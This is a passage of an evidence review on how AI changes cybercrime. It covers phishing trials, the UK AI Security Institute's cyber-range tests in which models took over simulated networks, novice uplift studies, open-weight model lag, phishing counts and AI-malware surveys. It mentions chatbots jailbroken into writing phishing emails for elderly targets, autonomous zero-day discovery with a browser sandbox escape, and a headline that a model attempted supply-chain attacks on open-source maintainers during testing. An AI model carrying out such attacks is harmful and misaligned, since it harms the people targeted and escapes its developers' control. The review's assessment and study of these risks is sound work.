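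Phishing emails written by people also did better than AI-written ones in 2023. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding and other colleagues tested emails on 112 participants. Czybik and colleagues report its click rates as up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. IBM also compared the two that year, and VentureBeat described ChatGPT's phishing emails in its headline as "nearly as convincing as a human".

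AI-written emails did worse than the experts' emails in 2023 but matched them in 2024, which Heiding and colleagues attribute to better models. Their own grading provides some separate evidence for this. Three quarters of the AI emails from 2023 needed changes to be credible or relevant, and none from 2024 did, though the 2023 figure seems to rest on only a handful of emails. But the 2024 AI also had a research tool that gave it an advantage over the experts. In the Braunschweig trial, which removed that advantage, the human author's emails again did better than the AI's.

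### The author or the subject of the email

Whether a person or a model writes a generic email seems to matter little. The two generic emails in Braunschweig did about equally well. Czybik and colleagues also describe a field study by Bethany and colleagues, which tested lateral phishing on 9,129 people at a university. In lateral phishing, the email appears to come from inside the organisation. The AI-written emails were about as effective as the human-written ones. In another study, Weinz and colleagues sent AI-written emails to 36,699 people at organisations of different sizes. More than 30% clicked in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and some of the AI-written emails did better than traditional ones.

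The topic of a phishing email can matter more than whether AI or a person wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment in which Goel, Williams and Dincelli sent eight simulated phishing emails, all written without AI, to 7,225 students. An email that threatened the students' course registration got clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% for all eight. That gap is wider than the one between AI and the human expert in Braunschweig.

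This makes comparisons between single emails hard to interpret. In Braunschweig, the human-written generic email was a fake password reset that resembled earlier training exercises, while the AI-written one was a survey invitation. The tailored emails mostly concerned conferences, seminars and collaborations. University staff have good reason to open emails on those subjects, which may explain some of the difference between tailored and generic emails. This problem affects the comparison between the human author and the AI less, because both used the same senders and similar subjects.

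Other researchers have asked people to judge emails instead of sending them simulated phishing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI emails based on public social media data less suspicious than real phishing emails from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Among the 35 AI emails, the more personal ones tended to arouse less suspicion (correlation −0.49). This supports the view that personal details are much of what makes a phishing email convincing. But the study again compared AI emails with ordinary phishing, so it provides little evidence on whether AI can outperform a skilled person who has the same details.

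Judging an email in a survey is also different from receiving one. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), survey participants said whether they would open a link in phishing emails with different amounts of workplace detail. People who know that a survey is about suspicious emails probably read more carefully than they would when busy at work.

### From a click to a real attack

The click rates in these trials cannot be used to predict how often real attacks succeed. Heiding's volunteers had just signed up for a study and were expecting emails related to it, and an offer of research work suits people at universities, both of which would raise the click rate. But 41 of the 101 neither clicked nor claimed their reward within a week, so some may never have read the email. The staff in Braunschweig had not volunteered, but the university had warned them a week before the emails started. Because of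 such differences, comparing the 54% from one trial with the 10% from the other is meaningless. Comparisons between groups in the same trial are safer, because everyone in it had the same warning or reason to expect an email.

Most of the participants were students or university staff. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) is an exception, with 108 older volunteers recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three emails written by chatbots, which the researchers had tricked into bypassing their safety rules. Meta AI wrote one of the emails without refusal or warning, even though the request stated its malicious purpose, and some of the recipients clicked. The trial tested whether chatbots would help a scammer and whether the resulting emails would fool anyone. Because AI wrote all of the emails, the trial could not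 test whether a human scammer would have done better.

These trials did not test the steps of an attack that come after a click. Click rates alone cannot show whether tailored emails attract curious people who click but give nothing away, or people who trust the sender and go on to follow the instructions on the page.

The click rates may also understate the practical advantage of tailoring, because outside a trial, spam filters would often stop generic emails before anyone could click on them. The researchers in Braunschweig exempted their emails from the university's filter, and Heiding's team sent theirs in batches of ten to avoid filters. Heiding's team also toned down the spam it used as a control because email services had blocked the original version.

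Tailored emails may get past filters more easily. When Czybik and colleagues ran their attacks through the university's commercial filter, it flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. But attackers who send thousands of emails tend to reuse the same senders and web addresses, which defenders can block once they have identified a campaign. In Braunschweig, defenders could have blocked the emails using only the names of the invented senders.

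## Tests of how much AI adds to hacking skill

The phishing trials ended when the target clicked. An attacker then still has to find flaws, write or adapt exploits and move through an unfamiliar network, which takes most of the skill in an intrusion. To test how well AI does this work, researchers give a model hacking tasks to do alone and see whether it can do what only experts used to do. They also give the same tasks to people with and without AI to see whether it helps novices match competent attackers.

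Models working alone have improved quickly, and at least two of them can now take over a well-defended test network. Trials with people found much smaller effects, but those trials used older AI. Agents from 2026 easily solved tasks that almost everyone in the larger trial had failed.

### Taking over a test network

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break a system's security to find a hidden piece of text. The hardest require the skills of someone with more than ten years' experience. No model could solve one of these expert tasks before April 2025, but a year later AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73%. In a later comparison covered by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Mythos Preview 69%, a difference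 within the margin of error.

These puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company with about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished in 6 of 10, as The Decoder reported. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-5.5 later took over a full simulated network too, according to The Decoder.

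AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and protective software on its computers. AISI had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research section in every run that finished. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), that was 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

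GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra got past Zero Energy's defences in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 in model fees, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Novelty and adaptability are two marks of a sophisticated attack, and here both came from the AI. AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show how the latest models from Anthropic or Google would perform.

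Progress has also been speeding up. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether this marks a new, faster trend.

### Finding unknown flaws

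Zero Energy is artificial, but the security company Irregular asks models to find zero-days in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on these challenges.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on all but the elite ones. The labels evidently don't match how difficult the challenges are for models, so it would be risky to conclude from the table that GPT-6 Astra has only one level left to master. It still fails against some real targets. In a separate Irregular test, which requires a model to plan a whole attack and recover from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

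OpenAI ran its own, longer tests. In one, summarised in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model received a browser's source code and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Human experts checked its findings but could not suggest ideas. The model found several zero-days and developed an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The first success took 29 hours. Investigators then discovered that the test version lacked some of the released browser's protections, so this success alone does not prove the attack would have worked on ordinary users.

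OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating at launch, and AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with the rating for both Astra models.

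AISI's tests measure the models' ability and have no comparison group, so they cannot measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A state agency that already employs people who could break into Zero Energy would gain speed and lower costs from such a model, while a petty criminal would gain a new ability.

### Novices with and without AI

Few researchers have run controlled trials with people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of two, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. In the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026, 157 participants attempted "attack chains", series of tasks that together make up an attack. A randomly chosen half had access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

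Most of the differences between results with and without AI were not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technically trained participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If about half the participants finished a chain, the formula used above for the phishing trials gives a margin of error of 16 percentage points for a comparison of all 157 people, and a larger one for the novices alone. The completion rate was also very unlikely to show an effect on the harder chains, because someone whom AI had helped with every task but the last would still have counted as a failure.

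AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. If criminals respond the same way, the number of people who attempt attacks could grow before the quality of the attacks does. Novices who completed a challenge with AI were 2.2 times faster than those who completed one without it, while technical participants were 1.4 times faster with AI. These differences were not significant either, and they cover only the people who succeeded, who may have differed between the groups. Refusals also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI had a request refused, and 40% of that half needed at least three follow-ups.

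The smaller trial, described in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, counted steps instead of completed attacks. (A script kiddie is an attacker who runs other people's programs without understanding them.) In 101 attempts by 38 novices, people with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). But getting one step further does not lead to more successful attacks if everyone still fails at a later step.

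### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

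Since the trial, the models had improved, and they now ran the tools themselves instead of advising a person who had to type the commands and interpret the errors. The follow-up can't separate the effects of these two changes. It also had no novice participants, so the claim that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference, although a fairly safe one for these challenges.

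The change matters for the dispute over whether AI replaces skill or multiplies it. A chatbot's user has to judge its advice, so a skilled user gets more from it. If an agent can do the whole job from a simple request, a novice attacker should get much the same result as an expert. Skill should still matter on tasks the agent cannot finish alone.

A large hacking contest supports the view that skill still matters. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and worse results for less skilled ones. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the weaker teams that used AI may have differed from those that did not. For example, they may have relied on AI because they were struggling.

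Random assignment within each skill level would remove that problem, though the study would also need enough people to average out differences in talent. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a single novice who used an AI agent for almost a year and compared the novice's results with those of 29 earlier contestants. A single case can show how a beginner learns, but it can't separate the effect of AI from that of ability or practice.

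The tasks should also be new, because a model may have learned published solutions during training. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live university contest with new challenges. Its 41 participants worked with AI, while AI agents attempted the same challenges alone. That design can show whether the human still adds anything, but measuring how much AI helps people would require a third group without AI.

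The hardest requirement is speed, because a trial that takes a year to plan, run and publish will usually have tested tools that attackers have already replaced. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the tasks that models can handle become more than three times as long in the eight months between the August 2025 models in RAND's trial and the April 2026 agents.

### What test networks leave out

In most of these tests, nobody tries to stop the attacker. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts.

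Tests without defenders reveal little about stealth, because a model can succeed in them by trying one thing after another. Suppose that each noisy action has a 1% chance of making a defender investigate. An attacker who needs 20 such actions has an 18% chance of being investigated, and one who needs 200 has an 87% chance. In a test without defenders, both would get a perfect score.

Zero Energy was easier than a real network in other ways. AISI turned off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router settings let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models' safeguards were also off, whereas the public versions are meant to refuse requests to carry out attacks.

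Other differences may have made the test harder than reality. Zero Energy followed many recommended practices, and it had no users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations have. Configuration mistakes also exist in real networks, often for years. A human guiding the model, or a larger budget, might also have improved the results. The lack of active defenders may be quite realistic for many victims, because having a security team does not guarantee a response. The Irish health service had several warnings before its ransomware attack and did not stop it.

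Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can detect the attacker and fight back. Such tests cost more, and their results will depend on how good the defenders are.

The price of an attempt suggests who could use an unreliable AI attacker. If a monitored network stopped 49 out of 50 attempts at $168 each, a successful break-in would cost $8,400 on average. A ransomware gang could afford that and would move on after each failure, leading to many more attempts. Failure matters more to a spy who wants one particular network, because it may alert the target.

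### How soon criminals get the same abilities

Companies can monitor the users of a closed model, refuse their requests and ban them, but they have no such control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. The time open models take to match a closed model's ability is therefore a rough guide to how soon criminals can use that ability without restrictions.

The latest estimate of that delay comes from *Open-weight models*, a tracker run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In October 2026, the leading open model on its index of cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI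 used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the delay has grown again.

If the six to seven months also applied to whole attacks, open models would match the closed ones on roughly these dates.

| Ability | Closed model | Open models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Solving RAND's challenges | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | August to September 2026 |
| Finishing The Last Ones in some attempts | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | October to November 2026 |
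| Finishing Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | May to June 2027 |

The first date may be too late, because AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, already did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's shorter tasks. Someone with a free model and a suitable agent program can therefore probably complete the tasks that nearly everyone in RAND's trial failed.

The later dates are less certain. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5, so open models seem to lag further behind on long attacks. AISI also warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. That July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed it significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI reached a similar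 conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the strongest open model when it was released.

Open models are already useful for some advanced work. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at about $1,000 per exploit, before users had received the updates. Starting from a fix is easier than finding a zero-day, but users who haven't received the update are as unprotected as they would be against a zero-day.

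Open models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, would cost $0.28 at its developer's prices. The two models had similar scores on the shorter tasks. An attacker who can wait a few months for an ability may therefore get it cheaply enough to make many more targets worth attacking.

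The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and blamed illegal resellers of access to AI models as well as cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

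## Malicious email observed since 2022

Email should be one of the first places where AI's effect on crime becomes visible, because chatbots have written fluent messages since late 2022 and security companies filter and store vast numbers of malicious emails. The companies' records can help show whether phishing has increased and how much of it AI writes. These are separate questions, since AI's share can grow without any rise in the total.

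### Is there more phishing?

The best-known public count of phishing comes from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), which collects phishing emails and web addresses from its member companies and emails forwarded by the public. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) defines an "attack" as a unique phishing site, the fake web page to which a message leads. A site counts once no matter how many links or emails criminals use to advertise it, so the series is closer to a count of campaigns than of attempts.

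| Year | Phishing sites | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 779,200 | 195,000 |
| 2020 | 1,845,814 | 461,000 |
| 2021 | 2,847,773 | 712,000 |
| 2022 | 4,744,699 | 1,186,000 |
| 2023 | 4,987,809 | 1,247,000 |
| 2024 | 3.76 million | 940,000 |
| 2025 | 3.88 million | 970,000 |
| January to June 2026 | 2,040,862 | 1,020,000 |

The totals up to 2022 come from an APWG press release, reprinted in Communications Today's *Phishing attacks continue to shatter records through end of 2022*. The 2024 total is from APWG (2026), and the 2025 total is the sum of the quarterly counts in APWG (2025) and APWG (2026).

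OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, near the end of the steepest growth in phishing, so most of the increase came before criminals had chatbots. The yearly number of phishing sites had already risen sixfold in three years, or about 83% a year. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* puts the growth at more than 150% a year, but its own totals do not support that figure.

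The count of phishing sites rose by a fifth in the first quarter of 2023, to a record 1,624,144, but fell to 999,956 by the third quarter. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes the drop partly to Freenom, a company that gave away domain names until January 2023. Criminals had used Freenom's domains for 14% of phishing attacks, so losing them can't explain all of the 38% fall. No quarter since has come close to the record. The latest, April to June 2026, had 1,069,681 sites, about a fifth fewer than the last quarter of 2022. The supply of free domain names seems to have affected the count more than free AI writing tools did.

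AI could still have increased the number of phishing emails without increasing the number of phishing sites. APWG also counts the different subject lines among the emails that people report, and that number should rise if AI makes emails easier to reword. Its monthly counts add up to about 253,000 subject lines in the last quarter of 2022, 68,000 a year later and 84,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This is weak evidence of a decline, because APWG received unusually many emails in late 2022 and mail systems now sometimes block people from forwarding phishing emails to it.

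A second series, the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, draws on feeds of reported web addresses, domain names and IP addresses. It shows 2,016,654 reports from August to October 2025. The number then fell for two quarters, to 1,536,540 in February to April 2026, before rising 43% to 2,198,814 in May to July. These four quarters can't show whether phishing changed in 2022, but they can be compared with APWG's recent figures. In early 2026, APWG's count was already growing while this one was still down. Both then rose sharply around the start of summer. APWG recorded 425,808 sites in June, a third more than in May and the most in any month since April 2023.

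Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) also describes a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of the third quarter of 2026. *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally* (Poireault, 2026) reports that phishing detections by the security company Proofpoint grew 1.5-fold worldwide, 4.5-fold in Europe and sixfold in the UK between July 2025 and September 2026. These figures come from Proofpoint's telemetry, the records its products collect from the machines and mailboxes they protect. Daniel Blackford, Proofpoint's head of threat research, said in November 2026 that attackers' use of AI had become widespread over the previous six to eight months.

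That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but the geography is less so. Attackers can use AI against any country, so it is unclear why AI would raise phishing so much more in Europe than elsewhere. Better translation might explain a surge in Germany or Italy, but not one in the UK, where criminals could always reuse their English emails. One company's telemetry can also change because it gained customers, improved its detection or had customers targeted by a few very large campaigns.

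Whether phishing appears to rise or fall can depend on what is counted. In August 2026, reports to Japan's anti-phishing council rose by about 24.5% to 82,338, while the number of phishing links in them fell by 8%, according to Security NEXT's *フィッシング攻撃の報告数が増加* (2026).

APWG's series shows no lasting rise after chatbots arrived. One may have begun around June 2026, when much more capable AI was available, but a few months of data are not enough to tell a new trend from an ordinary swing.

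### How detectors recognise AI writing

Researchers have to infer from an email's text whether AI wrote it. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish examples written by people from those written by language models. The classifier gives each new email a score, and the researchers choose the score above which an email counts as AI-written. Other detectors measure how predictable each word is, because models tend to pick more predictable words than people do.

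A stricter threshold for labelling emails as AI-written wrongly flags fewer emails that people wrote, but it also misses more AI-written ones. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes recognising text from an unfamiliar model as a largely unsolved problem. A detector trained on last year's models may therefore miss more emails each time criminals switch to a new model.

False positives matter most when AI use is rare. Take 10,000 emails, of which AI wrote 4%, and a detector that catches 90% of AI emails but also flags 5% of human ones. The share it flags is

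flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

which comes to 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4%. The detector flags 840 emails, and people wrote 480 of them. Anyone who took the result at face value would report more than double the true share. If AI had written none of the emails, the detector would still flag 5%.

Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this by reversing the formula:

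true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the true share were 50%, the same detector would flag 47.5%, slightly underestimating the share rather than overestimating it. Measuring the false-positive rate requires a large set of emails known to have been written by people. For malicious email, researchers can use messages sent before November 2022.

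### Half of spam, a seventh of targeted fraud

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda used this approach in the most thorough study so far of the share of malicious and unwanted email written with AI. They analysed hundreds of thousands of such emails that Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. They ran three detectors, calibrated on the emails from before ChatGPT's launch and on emails they had language models write. All three showed a steady rise in AI use after the launch.

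Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 AI wrote 51% of spam but only 14% of the emails used in business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment. The researchers took these figures from their most precise detector and regard them as conservative.

The AI-written emails were more formal than the human-written ones, with fewer grammatical errors and more sophisticated language. They conveyed no more urgency, although malicious emails commonly press readers to act quickly. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda compares this to marketers testing several versions of an advertisement, and thinks attackers are looking for wording that gets past filters and attracts more clicks. The lead author, Hao, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve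 the quality of their emails "rather than altering attack strategies".

The gap between 51% and 14% is too large for false positives to explain. If the detector had the error rates in the example above, which are probably worse than the real ones, the corrected shares would be about 54% and 11%. It could matter more if the detector missed AI-written emails at different rates in the two categories. Fraudulent requests from a supposed boss are often only a line or two long, which gives a detector little text to analyze, so AI's share of targeted fraud may have been higher than 14%. The sample also contained only emails that Barracuda had caught, so if AI helps emails evade filters, the most successful ones were missing.

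Calibration on old emails also has a weakness, because people's writing changes. People who read a lot of AI text or use a grammar checker may write emails that look more like a model's than emails from 2022 did. The false-positive rate in 2025 could therefore have been higher than the rate measured on old emails. This might have inflated the spam figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to have raised it from a small share to half.

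Spam includes ordinary bulk advertising as well as phishing, so the study does not show that AI wrote half of all attacks. Legitimate senders also use AI. Mimecast, another email security company, trained a detector to estimate how common AI writing is in email generally, without separating out malicious messages. Comparing malicious email with legitimate email would show whether criminals adopted AI faster than other senders.

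Spammers have more reason to use AI than fraudsters who target particular people. Filters look for repeated text, so rewording a message helps spam get past them. Spammers can't afford to tailor each email, but they can pay a cent for each of 100 reworded versions and send every version to 10,000 people, which adds one ten-thousandth of a cent per email. A fraudster who sends a few careful emails has little use for 100 versions, and writing was never the slow part of that work.

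Scripted Sparrow, which APWG considers the dominant group in business email compromise, illustrates how much of the work goes beyond writing emails. According to APWG, the group sends fake invoices for executive coaching and attaches an invented email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the victim's executives to make them credible. It also controls a large network of mule accounts to receive the money. A language model could write the exchange in seconds, but the group would still need the accounts.

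This group also drove much of an 88% rise in attempted wire-transfer fraud that Fortra, an APWG member, measured between the first and second quarters of 2026. Because a single gang can raise the count that much, a jump in attempts does not necessarily mean that more people have taken up the crime.

If cheaper attacks make smaller sums worth pursuing, the amounts that such fraudsters request should fall. The average request fell from $132,559 in the last quarter of 2022 to $61,732 in the second quarter of 2026. But it also fell by 64% in a single quarter of 2023, so the difference between two quarters is weak evidence for the prediction.

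Mass and targeted fraud may also be getting harder to tell apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) covers a campaign in which senders posing as chief executives sent a million emails. This kind of fraud used to rely on a few chosen targets, but at that scale it has the economics of spam, and rewording the text becomes useful.

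Together, the study and APWG's counts suggest that AI mostly replaced human writing in the first years instead of adding to it. The share of spam written by AI rose from almost nothing in late 2022 to half in April 2025, while the number of phishing sites APWG counted fell. The comparison is rough because the two sources measure different things, but the number of campaigns can stay flat even when AI writes a large share of the emails.

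The 14% figure is also more than a year and a half old, and models have become far better and cheaper since. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors behind the study, expected voice cloning to change targeted fraud most. TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* reports his prediction that impersonation will become much more effective once attackers widely adopt voice cloning.

### Long emails and a rise of 1,265%

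Other estimates of AI's share rest on much weaker evidence. *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by the security company Darktrace, reports that 33% of the malicious emails the company observed in 2025 had more than 1,000 characters, and takes this as a sign of "probable LLM usage". A thousand characters is only about 170 words, and scammers wrote much longer emails before language models existed, including those promising a share of a West African fortune. A chatbot can also write a two-sentence email if asked.

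An increase in long emails could still be informative, but Darktrace's 33% has no baseline from before ChatGPT to compare with. If 30% of malicious emails had passed 1,000 characters in early 2022, the 33% would suggest an increase of three percentage points, and even that could have come from a change in the kinds of scam. The Columbia and Barracuda researchers could make that comparison because their data began before ChatGPT's release.

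The security company SlashNext claimed in 2023 that phishing emails had risen by 1,265%, or almost 14-fold, since the launch of ChatGPT, and articles and presentations have repeated the figure since. APWG's count of phishing sites has never exceeded 1.6 million a quarter. The same rise from the last quarter of 2022 would have brought it to about 18 million.

A fourteenfold increase across the internet would be hard to reconcile with falling numbers of both sites and subject lines. The falling numbers don't strictly disprove the claim, because a company that counts emails can see a rise when APWG, which counts sites, sees none. An increase in one company's detections is easier to believe, but it would not show that ChatGPT was the cause.

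### Are the emails better?

Most phishing still looks like mass-market fraud. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted 2.9 million distinct emails reported to APWG between June 2025 and June 2026. Promotions made up 21.3%, invoices 16.2% and account warnings 12.9%. Only 0.2% concerned internal business matters, such as a request from a colleague. The true proportion is probably higher, since people can't report a message they never recognised as fake, and a company may not want to share one that mentions its internal affairs. Still, if AI had led most attackers to tailor their emails to the workplace, such emails should make up more than 0.2% of reports.

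Park and colleagues found that the share of invoice-themed phishing emails asking the recipient to phone or use a messaging service rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. Link-checking filters have nothing to examine in an email without a link, so attackers had a good reason to make this change with or without AI. AI might make it easier to staff the calls, but counts of emails can't show whether it does.

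Selena Larson, a threat researcher at Proofpoint, argues that AI has made some attackers worse. In a talk in Dublin on 11 November 2026, reported by Coker (2026) in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, she dismissed the idea that AI automatically makes attackers better as "marketing nonsense". Her main email example was TA4903, Proofpoint's name for a group that specialises in phishing and business email compromise.

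TA4903 used to send sophisticated emails impersonating US government bodies. Since it began using AI, the text of its emails is often unrelated to their subject lines and attachments, and some emails have no text. The group also builds most of its phishing sites with AI coding tools. Many of these sites are simple and have similar colours and layouts, which makes them easier to recognise.

A before-and-after comparison of one group is the right kind of evidence, but Larson chose TA4903 to illustrate sloppy work. If a group used AI to write good emails, researchers would have no reason to suspect AI, so examples of this kind will tend to be failures.

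The group's mistakes also look more like the result of missing checks than of bad writing. A blank email probably means that one step in an automated process failed and nobody looked at the result. Skipping that check may make sense for an attacker. If one email in ten goes out broken, sending 11% more makes up for it, and this can cost much less than paying someone to read them all. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. On this reading, TA4903 has traded quality for volume, but confirming that would require figures for how many emails the group sends and how many people fall for them.

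Darktrace, by contrast, describes AI-written phishing as increasingly tailored to particular organisations, their activities and individual employees, without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give phishing away. The trials with volunteers and university staff showed that AI can write effective tailored emails cheaply, but they did not measure how many criminals use it to do so.

AI seems most likely to improve malicious email through translation. *An LLM Agent-based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (2026), a paper about phishing aimed at senior executives, cites earlier work that links AI's better language skills to a sharp increase in attacks on Japanese users. Awkward Japanese used to expose many foreign scammers, and a language model removes that obstacle. The Barracuda data is unlikely to have captured this effect because most of the recipients were in countries where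 English is widely spoken.

Proofpoint's figures also give some support to the view that AI has improved the writing in malicious email. European users clicked on 8.3 of every 100 malicious messages that reached them, compared with 2.0 worldwide. Better writing in local languages could be one reason. Another is that European filters may stop more of the obvious messages, leaving only the convincing ones.

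Larson and Barracuda also disagree about the effect of good grammar. Barracuda thinks it makes emails more credible, while Larson thinks it can make them less so, because real people misspell words and rarely sound so polished. The answer probably depends on whom the attacker impersonates. Of the emails that Park and colleagues studied, 63.5% impersonated a company, and recipients expect a company's messages to be free of mistakes. But flawless formal prose could make an employee suspicious of a note that seems to come from a hurried colleague. Fraudsters can ask a model for a casual tone with a typo or two, but they have to know how that colleague writes.

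## Malware samples written with or running on AI

Companies that study malicious email have to infer from a message's style whether AI wrote it. Malware provides more evidence, because attackers often leave AI-written comments in the code and some programs contain the prompts they send to a model. But counts of "AI malware" often mix three different things.

AI-assisted malware is code that an attacker wrote partly or wholly with a language model. Once finished, it runs like any other program. Other malware sends requests to a language model while running on the infected computer, for example to get its next command. Ordinary malware that borrows an AI brand may contain no AI at all. A typical example is a hidden cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its file name. The name helps trick people into opening the file, so a count of such files reflects the popularity of AI products more than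 their usefulness to attackers.

Two security companies have studied large collections of these malware samples and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Unit 42 found mostly research code that had never reached a victim, while Arctic Wolf concluded that writing malware with AI had become routine.

### Twelve files out of 405

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 files with any connection to AI, even if that was only an AI brand name. The files came from published research, the company's own analysis service and VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus programs. When Unit 42 searched its telemetry, it found that 12 of the files (3%) had appeared on customers' computers, and the company's products had detected all 12.

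Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations, files that companies used to test their own defences, and AI-branded malware. Some of the demonstrations could not have made money because they directed ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover funds.

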